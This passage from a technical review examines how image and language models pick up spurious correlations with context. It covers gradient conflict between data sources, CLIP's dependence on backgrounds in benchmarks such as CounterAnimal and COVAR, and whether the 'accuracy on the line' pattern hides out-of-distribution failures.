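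The main obstacle is the amount of training an exact calculation requires. For MetaShift's 26 training subsets, it would mean training on every combination of them, about 67 million in all. Ghorbani and Zou therefore add data in randomly sampled orders and stop when more data hardly changes performance.

### Removing the conflict from the training step

Another option is to keep all the data and change how the gradients combine. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, developed a method called PCGrad for networks that learn several tasks at once. If two tasks have gradients with a negative inner product, PCGrad replaces gᵢ with

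gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

and changes gⱼ in the same way, using the original gᵢ. This removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other.

PCGrad would help in the two-feature model, but someone would have to label the exceptions first. When exceptions make up 10% of the images, the majority groups contribute (−0.45, −0.9) to the average gradient and the exceptions contribute (−0.05, +0.1). Ordinary training adds these, so the weights after one step are proportional to (1, 1.6), and the model gets every exception wrong. PCGrad changes the two gradients to (−0.72, −0.36) and (−0.08, +0.04), so the weights are proportional to (1, 0.4), and the model classifies all four groups correctly.

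Yu and colleagues write that "conflicting gradients are not detrimental on their own", because the average gradient still lowers the average loss. They expect harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature. The step then mostly benefits one task, and the first-order formula overestimates that task's gain and underestimates the damage to the other. On a set of simulated robot tasks, PCGrad improved performance by more than 30 percentage points.

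*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step. With three or more tasks, the result also depends on the order in which PCGrad compares them. PCGrad works best with a random order, which suggests that removing the opposing part is not always right.

### Adding a hospital can lower accuracy

The example with three subsets showed that adding data can make a model worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same effect with real chest X-rays. They used four datasets from different hospitals and nine labels, eight of which indicated either a specific disease or any disease. For each label, they trained one network on a single dataset and another on that dataset plus a second. They tested both networks on the same set of X-rays, which included images from both datasets.

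Worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 cases (43%), even though the added data made the training set more like the test set. The groups were sick and healthy patients from each source. When Compton and colleagues kept the size of the training set constant, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of cases.

The likely cause is a new spurious correlation. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the X-rays in one dataset and 1.3% in another. Within either dataset, the source doesn't help predict who is ill, but in the combined data an X-ray from the first is five times as likely to show pneumonia as one from the second. The source is also easy to recognise, since a network could tell two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using 8 × 8 pixels from the centre of the image.

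If a network uses the source as a clue, it should improve on sick patients from the hospital with more disease and healthy patients from the other, and get worse on the remaining groups. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases. Adding a hospital almost always helped with enlarged hearts but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to see. Worst-group accuracy was poor to begin with, at a median of 36% for enlarged hearts and 16% for pneumonia.

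Compton and colleagues then removed healthy patients from one dataset until the disease was equally common in both. This balancing raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had hurt, but the combined data beat a single hospital's data in only 33 of those. Balancing lowered accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had not hurt, probably because it discards images. A hospital that wants to add outside data should therefore compare disease rates first and test each group separately afterwards.

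### Conflicts between sources of text

Language models learn from mixtures of web pages, books, code and text in many languages. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a mixture as a set of weights, one for each source, that add up to one. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes several ways to choose the weights from small experiments. One is to train small models on different mixtures, then use regression to predict the performance of models trained on other mixtures. MetaShift uses a similar regression, but it measures the results of single training steps instead of whole runs.

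Gradients from different sources conflict less often in large language models than one might expect. Li, Deng and colleagues (*PiKE*, 2025) trained a model with a billion weights on six languages and one with 750 million on six kinds of English text. They measured the cosine of the angle between gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when their directions are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The cosine rarely fell below −0.1 for pairs of languages and was mostly positive for the kinds of English text. PCGrad therefore had little conflict to correct and did about as well as ordinary mixing.

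By contrast, *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) describes conflicts between varied sources as frequent, and reports that carefully choosing the examples in each batch makes them rarer. Li and colleagues observe that conflicts are common in smaller language models and in vision, so model size may explain part of the disagreement.

A cosine near zero does not rule out harm either. The inner product is a sum over all the weights, so agreement in one part of a network can cancel out conflict in another. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) studied a model that learned mathematics and question answering together by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards for the model's answers. The cosine between the two tasks stayed close to zero throughout, yet the model's performance in mathematics later fell. The paper traces the damage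 to parts of the network that both tasks use.

Average scores can hide similar effects. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained on several subjects with one trained only on mathematics, using 30 competition problems and 64 attempts at each. The model trained on several subjects did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. A 16 to 11 split could easily be due to chance, so this is weak evidence of an overall benefit.

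In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) used complete training runs to measure how much training on one language helps or harms another. They trained a model on 42 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of one language, then counted how many tokens a model trained on equal amounts of two languages needed to reach the same loss. A model that needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the original language, would score zero because the second language had no effect. A model that needed 63 billion would score +0.5, and one that needed 105 billion would score −0.5.

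Longpre and colleagues measured how languages affect each other in 80 pairs and estimated the rest of a 38 × 38 table. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so a second language usually did harm. Li and colleagues, however, found that gradients rarely conflict. Both findings could hold if languages compete for a model's limited capacity, since this competition may not be visible in single training steps. Consistent with this, Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages did less harm to larger models.

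In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) made Data Shapley practical for language models by computing it separately for each training step. In a first-order approximation, the effects of the texts in a batch add up, so the sequence in which texts are included no longer matters and the value of a text equals its TracIn score. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the error of this approximation was generally below 10%.

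Wang and colleagues used a more exact version to score part of the Pile, a large text collection that its creators had already filtered. About 16% of the training texts had a negative value. When the researchers removed these texts and trained the model again, it needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. MetaShift's conflict experiment lacks this kind of retraining test. However, the test shows the effect of removing all the negative texts together, not the effect of removing each one.

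The value of a source can also change during training. When Wang and colleagues measured contributions to a mathematical text, general web pages helped during the first steps, then did harm, and finally had almost no effect. *FastMix* (2026), which adjusts the mixture while a model trains, found that some sources mattered most early on and others only after long training. A single score for the whole run could lead someone to remove a source that helped early on.

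## Do large pretrained vision models still depend on context?

Most networks in the earlier experiments were first trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs. Many newer systems start instead from CLIP or one of its successors. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web, and it does much better than ImageNet-trained networks on several established tests of distribution shift. This could mean that CLIP no longer uses the context, or that it still does but fails less often.

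Web-scale training also makes it hard to say which tests are out-of-distribution. A dog in front of a shelf is a new context for a classifier trained only on dogs with boats and surfboards, but almost certainly not for CLIP, whose 400 million training images from the web probably include many dogs near shelves. Outsiders can't check because OpenAI's dataset is private, so researchers often study versions of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images.

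### How the context enters CLIP's predictions

CLIP has one network that computes embeddings of images and another that computes embeddings of text. Training makes the embedding of each image more similar to the embedding of its own caption than to those of other images' captions. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training images for the task.

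Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, derive the score that ideal training of this kind would give to an image x and a caption c:

f(x, c) = τ ln [P(c | x) / P(c)] + b(x)

Here τ is a positive constant and b(x) is the same for every caption, so neither affects which caption scores highest. If the captions name only the animal, the fraction is the product of the core term and the context term in Yang and colleagues' formula, without their class term, the frequency of the label. CLIP's training method therefore corrects for class imbalance but not for the influence of context.

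In the earlier example of a blurred photograph, the shape favours dog by 4 to 1 and the indoor setting favours cat by 9 to 1. If CLIP had learned perfectly from such data, the caption for cat would score τ ln(9/4) higher than the caption for dog, and CLIP would make the same mistake as an ordinary classifier.

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion through theoretical analysis and experiments that fine-tuned CLIP on images with artificial spurious features. CLIP's training objective made it no more robust than ordinary supervised training would. Any advantage must come from elsewhere, most likely the data. If cats and dogs appear in so many places on the web that an indoor scene is hardly evidence for either, the context term is close to 1 and does little harm.

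### Training CLIP without drawings

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) tested how much CLIP's success in a domain depends on having trained on it. The study looked at a change of style, not context, by comparing photographs with sketches, paintings and clip art ("renditions"). Earlier work had removed near copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

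Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead tried to remove the whole domain. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to recognise photographs and renditions, and ran these on about 200 million images. They kept only the images that the classifiers labelled with high confidence, which were 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets, then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images.

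| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions was less than half as high when the training data excluded them. The true gap may be larger, because some renditions may have remained in the training data. The researchers set the photograph classifier to a precision of 98%, so about a million of the 57 million "photographs" may be something else.

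The photographs did help a little, since CLIP needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions when the training set contained more photographs. The relative loss from leaving renditions out was about the same for 4 million training images as for 57 million, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist in larger datasets. Their prediction is an extrapolation, since some newer models learned from 10 billion images or more.

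A comparable test of context would require removing, for example, every indoor photograph of a dog from the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect similar results for other domains but acknowledge that some are harder to define and therefore to filter out.

### Images that CLIP already matches to their labels

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) sorted the test images without changing the pretrained model. They first measured how similar each test image was to its nearest neighbour among LAION's 400 million images. This similarity only weakly predicted whether a fine-tuned model would classify the image correctly.

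A different measure, the alignment score, predicted accuracy much better. It is the cosine similarity between an image and a caption containing the image's correct label, computed before any fine-tuning. After models were fine-tuned on other domains, their accuracy was close to zero on images with the lowest scores and almost perfect on those with the highest.

Teterwak and colleagues then split the images in five of DomainBed's datasets at a score of 0.21, a threshold they describe as somewhat subjective. They discarded images below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the five datasets, and separately for Terra Incognita, which consists of camera-trap images.

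| Method | Five datasets, high scores | Five datasets, low scores | Camera traps, high scores | Camera traps, low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 | 36.8 | 4.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 42.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 63.5 | 19.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 93.4 | 83.2 |

CLIPood, the best single method on average, fine-tunes CLIP while keeping its weights and outputs close to the originals. Its accuracy is 28 points lower on the images with low scores. But even a model trained on the test domain loses 15 points on them, so about half of CLIPood's drop could be because these images are harder. The gap between the two models grows from 6 to 19 points on these images.

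Ordinary fine-tuning with ERM can also reduce accuracy. On the images with high scores, it lowered CLIP's average from 79.0% to 71.1%. Teterwak and colleagues attribute such losses to forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites useful features from pretraining.

Of the five datasets, the camera traps come closest to a pure change of context. CLIPood is 30 points behind the model fine-tuned on the test domain there, even on images with high scores. Web-scale pretraining has therefore not solved the problem that Beery and colleagues measured in 2018.

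Teterwak and colleagues call the two groups "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", but the score measures how well CLIP learned to match an image to its label, not whether the training data contained similar images. The score also tended to be lower for small objects in every dataset except the camera traps. Zero-shot classification compares the same image-label similarities, so a low score makes a zero-shot error likely by construction. It is more informative that fine-tuning corrected so few of these errors.

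### Finding unusual backgrounds for CLIP

Wang and colleagues had already argued that older benchmarks were a poor test of CLIP because their designers had looked for the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks. They built CounterAnimal to find CLIP's own weaknesses, in four steps:

1. Collect 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife.
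2. Remove wrong labels, damaged images and photographs in which the animal is mostly hidden or too small.
3. Label each background by hand as, for example, snow, grass, water or sky.
4. Run a CLIP model on the photographs and keep the animals for which its accuracy differs by more than five percentage points between backgrounds.

For each of the remaining 45 animals, photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy formed the easy group, and those with the background that gave the lowest formed the hard group. There are 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. CLIP chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels and recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

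Across all animals, the CLIP model used to choose the groups scored 67.1% on the easy photographs and 37.0% on the hard ones. This 30-point drop probably overstates the effect of the background. Groups averaged about 146 photographs, so their scores can easily differ by five points by chance, and picking the best and worst of several backgrounds exaggerates such differences. The other 20 CLIP models were not used to choose the groups, so their results are more reliable. All of them did worse on the hard photographs, by 9 to 24 points.

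ImageNet-trained networks lost less accuracy between the groups than CLIP did. This doesn't show that they are more robust in general, because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose groups that were difficult for CLIP.

### How much of the drop comes from the background?

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) argues that low accuracy on a group does not prove that the background caused the errors. In CounterAnimal, for example, the easy flamingo photos show the birds in water and the hard ones show them in the sky, so the bird's pose may change along with the background.

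Agarwal and colleagues developed a method to find the parts of an image that a prediction depends on. It divides the image into small patches and groups those with similar embeddings. It then blocks CLIP's access to one group at a time and measures how much the similarity between the image and the predicted label falls. If CLIP mislabels an animal and the important patches lie mostly outside the animal, the method counts the error as background-driven.

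A CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background drove 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard ones. These errors affected 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they account for only 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the groups. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

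This is good evidence that CounterAnimal does not isolate the background, but it probably understates the background's influence. In Yang and colleagues' formula, the context matters most when the core features leave two labels almost equally likely, as with a jaguar and a cheetah. The background could then determine which label the model chooses even if most of the similarity to either label came from the animal, and the method would not count the resulting error as background-driven. Because the method counts only errors, it also misses correct answers that depend on the background. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a water ouzel, a bird that CLIP recognised by the water around it.

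To control the background directly, Agarwal and colleagues created a dataset called COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, including birds, reptiles, airships and locomotives. An image-editing model then placed each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track, which produced 33,000 images. They also made versions that changed the object's size, the viewpoint or the position, for a total of 396,000 images.

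The same CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on images with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Backgrounds caused 15.6% of errors, about twice the share in CounterAnimal.

The 23.8 points include any damage done by the editing, because the baseline is unedited photographs. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two sets of edited images. A similar control for COVAR would use the editing model to replace each background with another typical one.

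COVAR's results for smaller objects fit the formula well. When Agarwal and colleagues shrank the object, all 18 models they tested became much less accurate, and the share of background-driven errors rose to between 28% and 51%. A small object provides less evidence about its shape, so the context has more influence on the prediction.

### Do larger models depend less on context?

CounterAnimal's results for models of different sizes show that a model can fail less often and still depend on the context. All the models in this table learned from the same two billion LAION images. The last column divides the error rate on hard photographs by the error rate on easy ones.

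| Model, from smallest to largest | Easy photographs | Hard photographs | Drop in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

The largest model makes half as many errors as the smallest on both easy and hard photographs, so it is still almost twice as likely to misclassify a hard photograph as an easy one. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust because their accuracy drops less from easy to hard photographs. The larger models are better at recognising animals, but the figures do not show that they rely less on the background.

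*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), a much larger comparison, found that model size does not reliably help. It tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion weights, using zero-shot classification on three datasets. It used ImageNet to measure general accuracy. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blonde hair, which is rare among the men in the dataset.

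The third dataset, UrbanCars, consists of composite images. Each shows a city car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a pickup, in front of a city or country background. Each image also includes a second object typical of one of the two settings, such as a traffic light or a cow. These combinations make eight groups. In the hardest ones, the background and the second object both match the other kind of car.

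The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if two quantities put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are often trained on better data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Across 26 such comparisons, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, 0.6 points lower on CelebA's worst group and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars' worst group. The UrbanCars results varied widely. The larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so the average is weak evidence that size reduces worst-group accuracy. In one family, worst-group accuracy was 82.4% for the smallest model, 34.4% for the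 next and 50.4% for the largest.

Such large swings may also come from a model's tendency to favor one answer. A zero-shot model that tends to answer "city car" whatever the background has low accuracy on country cars, and therefore low worst-group accuracy, even if it ignores the context. Different captions could change this tendency. When Sarridis and colleagues used another set of captions, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

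Another result is better evidence about context. The correlation between model size and performance was 0.52 when the background and the second object both matched the car, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Both sets of images include city cars and country cars, so a general preference for one answer would affect both sets. Larger models therefore seem to gain most when the context points to the right answer.

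Training data had a more consistent effect. The correlation between the number of training images and performance was 0.53 when both clues matched the car and 0.54 when both conflicted with it. Selecting the images carefully may also matter. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. These averages cover different kinds of model, so they don't support Sarridis and colleagues' conclusion that filtering alone explains the gap. However, when the researchers compared models of the same kind, those trained on filtered and larger datasets also tended to do better.

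### Hard images for models that answer questions

Newer vision-language models can answer questions about an image. To test them, Lin and colleagues selected hard images from two collections of everyday photographs and two of street scenes. Annotators had already marked objects in these images. Lin and colleagues used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name matched the image. A model flagged an object if its score was below a threshold or if another object's name scored higher. Objects flagged by both models went into the hard set, and those flagged by only one went into an easier set. People then checked a sample.

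The resulting benchmark, OODBench, has about 18,000 hard and 22,000 easier yes-or-no questions. Half ask whether the image contains an object, and half ask whether it does not, so a model that always says "yes" scores 50%.

| Model | Ordinary images | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
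| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |

GPT-4o came out in 2024 and the other models are from the same period, so these scores don't describe the strongest current models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on both ordinary and hard images.

The 27-point drop for GPT-4o reflects more than context, because the hard set includes objects with an unusual shape or appearance as well as objects that have little to do with the main scene. Lin and colleagues also chose to use two scoring models partly because this made the benchmark harder. Most of the models they tested scored lower on images selected by two scoring models than on images selected by one, three or four. They also argue that using two best approximates what is unfamiliar to large models.

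### Cropping to the animal

Removing an object's surroundings tests more directly whether a model needs them. *A²* does this without anyone marking where the object is. A small vision network, DINOv2 ViT-S, maps how much each part of the image influences its embedding. The method then crops the square with the highest total on this map, enlarges it and passes it to a larger model to classify.

On ImageNet, the smallest DINOv2 network placed 74.5% of its attention inside the box that annotators had drawn around the object, compared with 67.6% for the largest. CLIP models showed no such decline with size.

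The effect of cropping on zero-shot CLIP depended on the dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for MetaShift Animals, where it gives worst-class accuracy.

| Dataset | Whole image | Crop |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 46.9% | 64.5% |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| MetaShift Animals | 58.8% | 54.7% |

The gain on Waterbirds shows that the background had misled CLIP there. The labels may be part of the reason, since a caption with the word "waterbird" could match a picture of water regardless of which bird is in it. The animal names in MetaShift Animals do not mention a place.

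On MetaShift Animals, the surroundings may have helped CLIP, or the crop may have cut off useful parts of the animal. Each crop covers only about 8% of the image, so either could explain the result. A classifier that used two crops and DINOv2 embeddings also had lower accuracy on the worst class (70.8%) than one that used whole images (75.9%).

The test contexts in MetaShift Animals are new to a classifier trained on the dataset's training images, but they may not be new to zero-shot CLIP, which does not use those images. CLIP may have learned from web photographs of elephants in water or with umbrellas, two of the test contexts. Its average accuracy of 90.4% on whole images is therefore evidence that it seldom fails on these photographs, but not that it can handle contexts absent from its training.

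A model can benefit from not being trained on the task. On the cat-and-dog task, zero-shot CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 76.8% for a classifier trained on the task's images using embeddings from the largest DINOv2 network. CLIP never learned the misleading link between animal and place in those images, though it may also simply be better at recognising cats and dogs.

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found that classifying images with captions in CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than training linear classifiers on its image embeddings. They also split the embeddings into thousands of components and estimated how much each contributed to a prediction. Hundreds of components contributed for unexpected reasons, including double meanings, text in the image and spurious correlations, and larger versions of CLIP had the same problem.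 In a test on skin lesions, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings relied on background features, and correcting this made it more robust.

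## When does a benchmark score hide failures?

In the CounterAnimal test, larger CLIP models scored higher on both the easy and the hard photographs, but even the largest misclassified hard photographs almost twice as often as easy ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) also found that models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy had higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. This pattern held across many types of model and in tests that included variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, camera-trap photographs and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose.

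### The line and what people conclude from it

The accuracies form a nearly straight line only after a probit transform, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where gaining one point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

Suppose the transformed OOD accuracy is always half the transformed ID accuracy. A model with 84.1% ID accuracy then has 69.1% OOD accuracy, and a model with 97.7% has 84.1%. Both are on the line, although the first loses 15 percentage points under the shift and the second almost 14. The line shows how models compare with each other, so it can be straight even when every model fails more often in the new context.

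Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that many people take the line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If such correlations were rare, improving a model's ordinary accuracy would be the best way to prepare it for new contexts. The strong results of ordinary training (ERM) in DomainBed seem to support this approach. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen describes a related tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

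### Similar models can produce a line

Damien Teney and colleagues objected in 2023 that earlier studies had tested too narrow a selection of models. According to Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, Teney's team found other patterns on some real datasets when it tested a more diverse selection, including patterns with no strong positive correlation.

The running example of cats and dogs shows why the selection matters. As before, the animals are in their usual place in 90% of the training images but only 50% of the test images. Each classifier classifies some images by place and the rest by the animal's shape, which is equally reliable in both places.

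| Classifier | Share of images in which it goes by place | Accuracy when it goes by shape | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 85% | 65% |
| C | 50% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| D | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| E | 100% | – | 90% | 50% |

If we tested only A, B and C, which differ in how well they recognise animals, we would find that OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. We would find the opposite if we tested only D, B and E, which have the same three ID accuracies but differ in how much they rely on the place. Networks that learn from the same data in the same way may well differ mainly in skill, and the line relating their ID and OOD accuracy then doesn't show how much they all rely on context.

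Amartya Sanyal and colleagues found that noisy labels can also break the pattern. To memorise wrong labels, a model has to use irrelevant details of the images. This may do little harm until those details change in the test data.

### Which shifts expose reliance on context

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the test data is often at fault. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), three of the same researchers describe one such condition. The association between the label and the non-causal feature must be reversed in the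 test data, or be sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

The cat-and-dog example shows what "sufficiently" means. Let q be the share of animals in their usual place, and suppose shape is right 80% of the time. Relying on place instead of shape lowers accuracy only if q is below 0.8. If q falls from 0.9 in training to 0.85 in the test, the association is weaker, but a model that relies on place still scores higher than one that relies on shape.

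Sanmi Koyejo, one of the paper's authors, gives Stanford HAI a medical example. In a set of chest X-rays, many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that learned to detect tubes could miss patients who had not yet been treated. Testing it at a second hospital would not reveal the problem if most of that hospital's X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed tubes, because the model would still score well. The test needs to include enough untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

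Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test robustness to spurious correlations but its shift does not make those correlations harmful. They examined leading OOD datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most showed accuracy on the line and only a few were well specified. Stanford HAI reports that they also found spurious correlations were a concern in CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. To find more suitable datasets, the researchers recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can abruptly change a previously stable association.

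On a misspecified benchmark, a method can score lower because it reduces reliance on context. With q = 0.85, classifier D, which ignores the place, scores 80%, while E, which ignores the animal, scores 85%. The failure of specialised methods to beat ERM on such a test is therefore weak evidence that they do not reduce this reliance, though it is not evidence that they do. The larger gains that Yang and colleagues measured on datasets such as Waterbirds, where the test breaks the link between label and background, fit this explanation.

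However, inferring misspecification from the line alone is risky, because classifiers A, B and C form a rising line even with q = 0.5, when the shift does expose the shortcut. The line can therefore come from a test that penalizes shortcuts too little or from models that are too similar, and only a diverse set of models can distinguish the two.

Benchmarks can also leave out one kind of shift entirely. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that in the prevailing datasets for domain generalisation, a single classifier does well in every domain. They study the case where the best classifier differs substantially between domains, which is a form of concept shift. Good results on the usual datasets are weak evidence that a method will work in that case.

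### Searching for images on which better models do worse

A misspecified test set can still contain images that expose the shortcut. In the example with q = 0.85, the rare combinations of animal and place make up 15% of the test:

| Classifier | ID accuracy | Animals in their usual place | Animals in the other place | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 85% | 90% | 40% | 82.5% |
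| E | 90% | 100% | 0% | 85% |

Out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy over the whole test set, but falls from 80% to zero on the images of animals in the other place. These images would be easy to find with labels for the place, but most datasets don't label every feature a model might use.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to look for such images without context labels. It works as follows:

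1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data, varying the type of network, the pretraining and the settings.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out ID images and apply the probit transform.
3. Record which OOD images each model classifies correctly, in a table with one row per model and one column per image.
4. Choose a subset size S and search for S images on which the correlation between the models' ID and OOD accuracy is as low as possible.
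5. Compute the correlation on these images again, using models that played no part in the search.

The correlation is Pearson's, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one. Trying every subset in step 4 is impossible, so the method gives each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

correlation + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

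The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets its strength.

For Terra Incognita, the researchers trained models on three camera locations and tested them on a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 over all 6,122 test images but −0.77 on 1,000 selected images. The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while those left out included daylight photographs of bobcats in the centre of the frame.

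The result was most striking for chest X-rays. The models learned from four datasets to tell X-rays with a medical finding from those without one, and were tested on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 across the whole test set but −0.60 on 55,000 selected X-rays, and those images made up more than three quarters of the set.

For each dataset, the next table gives the largest subset found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. VLCS combines photographs from four collections, and Camelyon contains tissue slides from several hospitals.

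| Dataset | All OOD examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

These subsets vary greatly in size. In PACS, where the test images are sketches, the reversal is limited to a small fraction of the images, and the correlation is already about zero when the subset contains 60% of them.

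A negative correlation shows that accuracy on a subset tends to fall as overall accuracy rises, but not by how much. If one model is a point worse than another on the 55,000 selected X-rays but at least as good overall, it must be at least 3.3 points better on the other 16,433. The losses on the large subset are therefore probably small compared with the gains elsewhere. For Terra Incognita, the subset with the reversed trend is a much smaller part of the test, so the losses on it could be larger without affecting the overall trend.

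### Would the search find a pattern in any data?

A search through thousands of images could easily find a subset on which particular models show the desired pattern by chance. The main protection against this is testing the subset on separate models. If the reversal had come only from chance errors, it should have disappeared with new models, but it did not.

Different models can still be very similar, such as two ResNets of different depths. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried using each family of networks only in the search or only in the test. This weakened the correlations but did not change the conclusion. Rank correlations, which a few extreme models hardly affect, gave similar results.

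They compared the selected images with three other kinds of subset:

| How the images were chosen | Correlation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | Strongly positive, as for the full test set |
| Most often misclassified | Near zero |
| Farthest from the training images in CLIP's embedding | Often positive |

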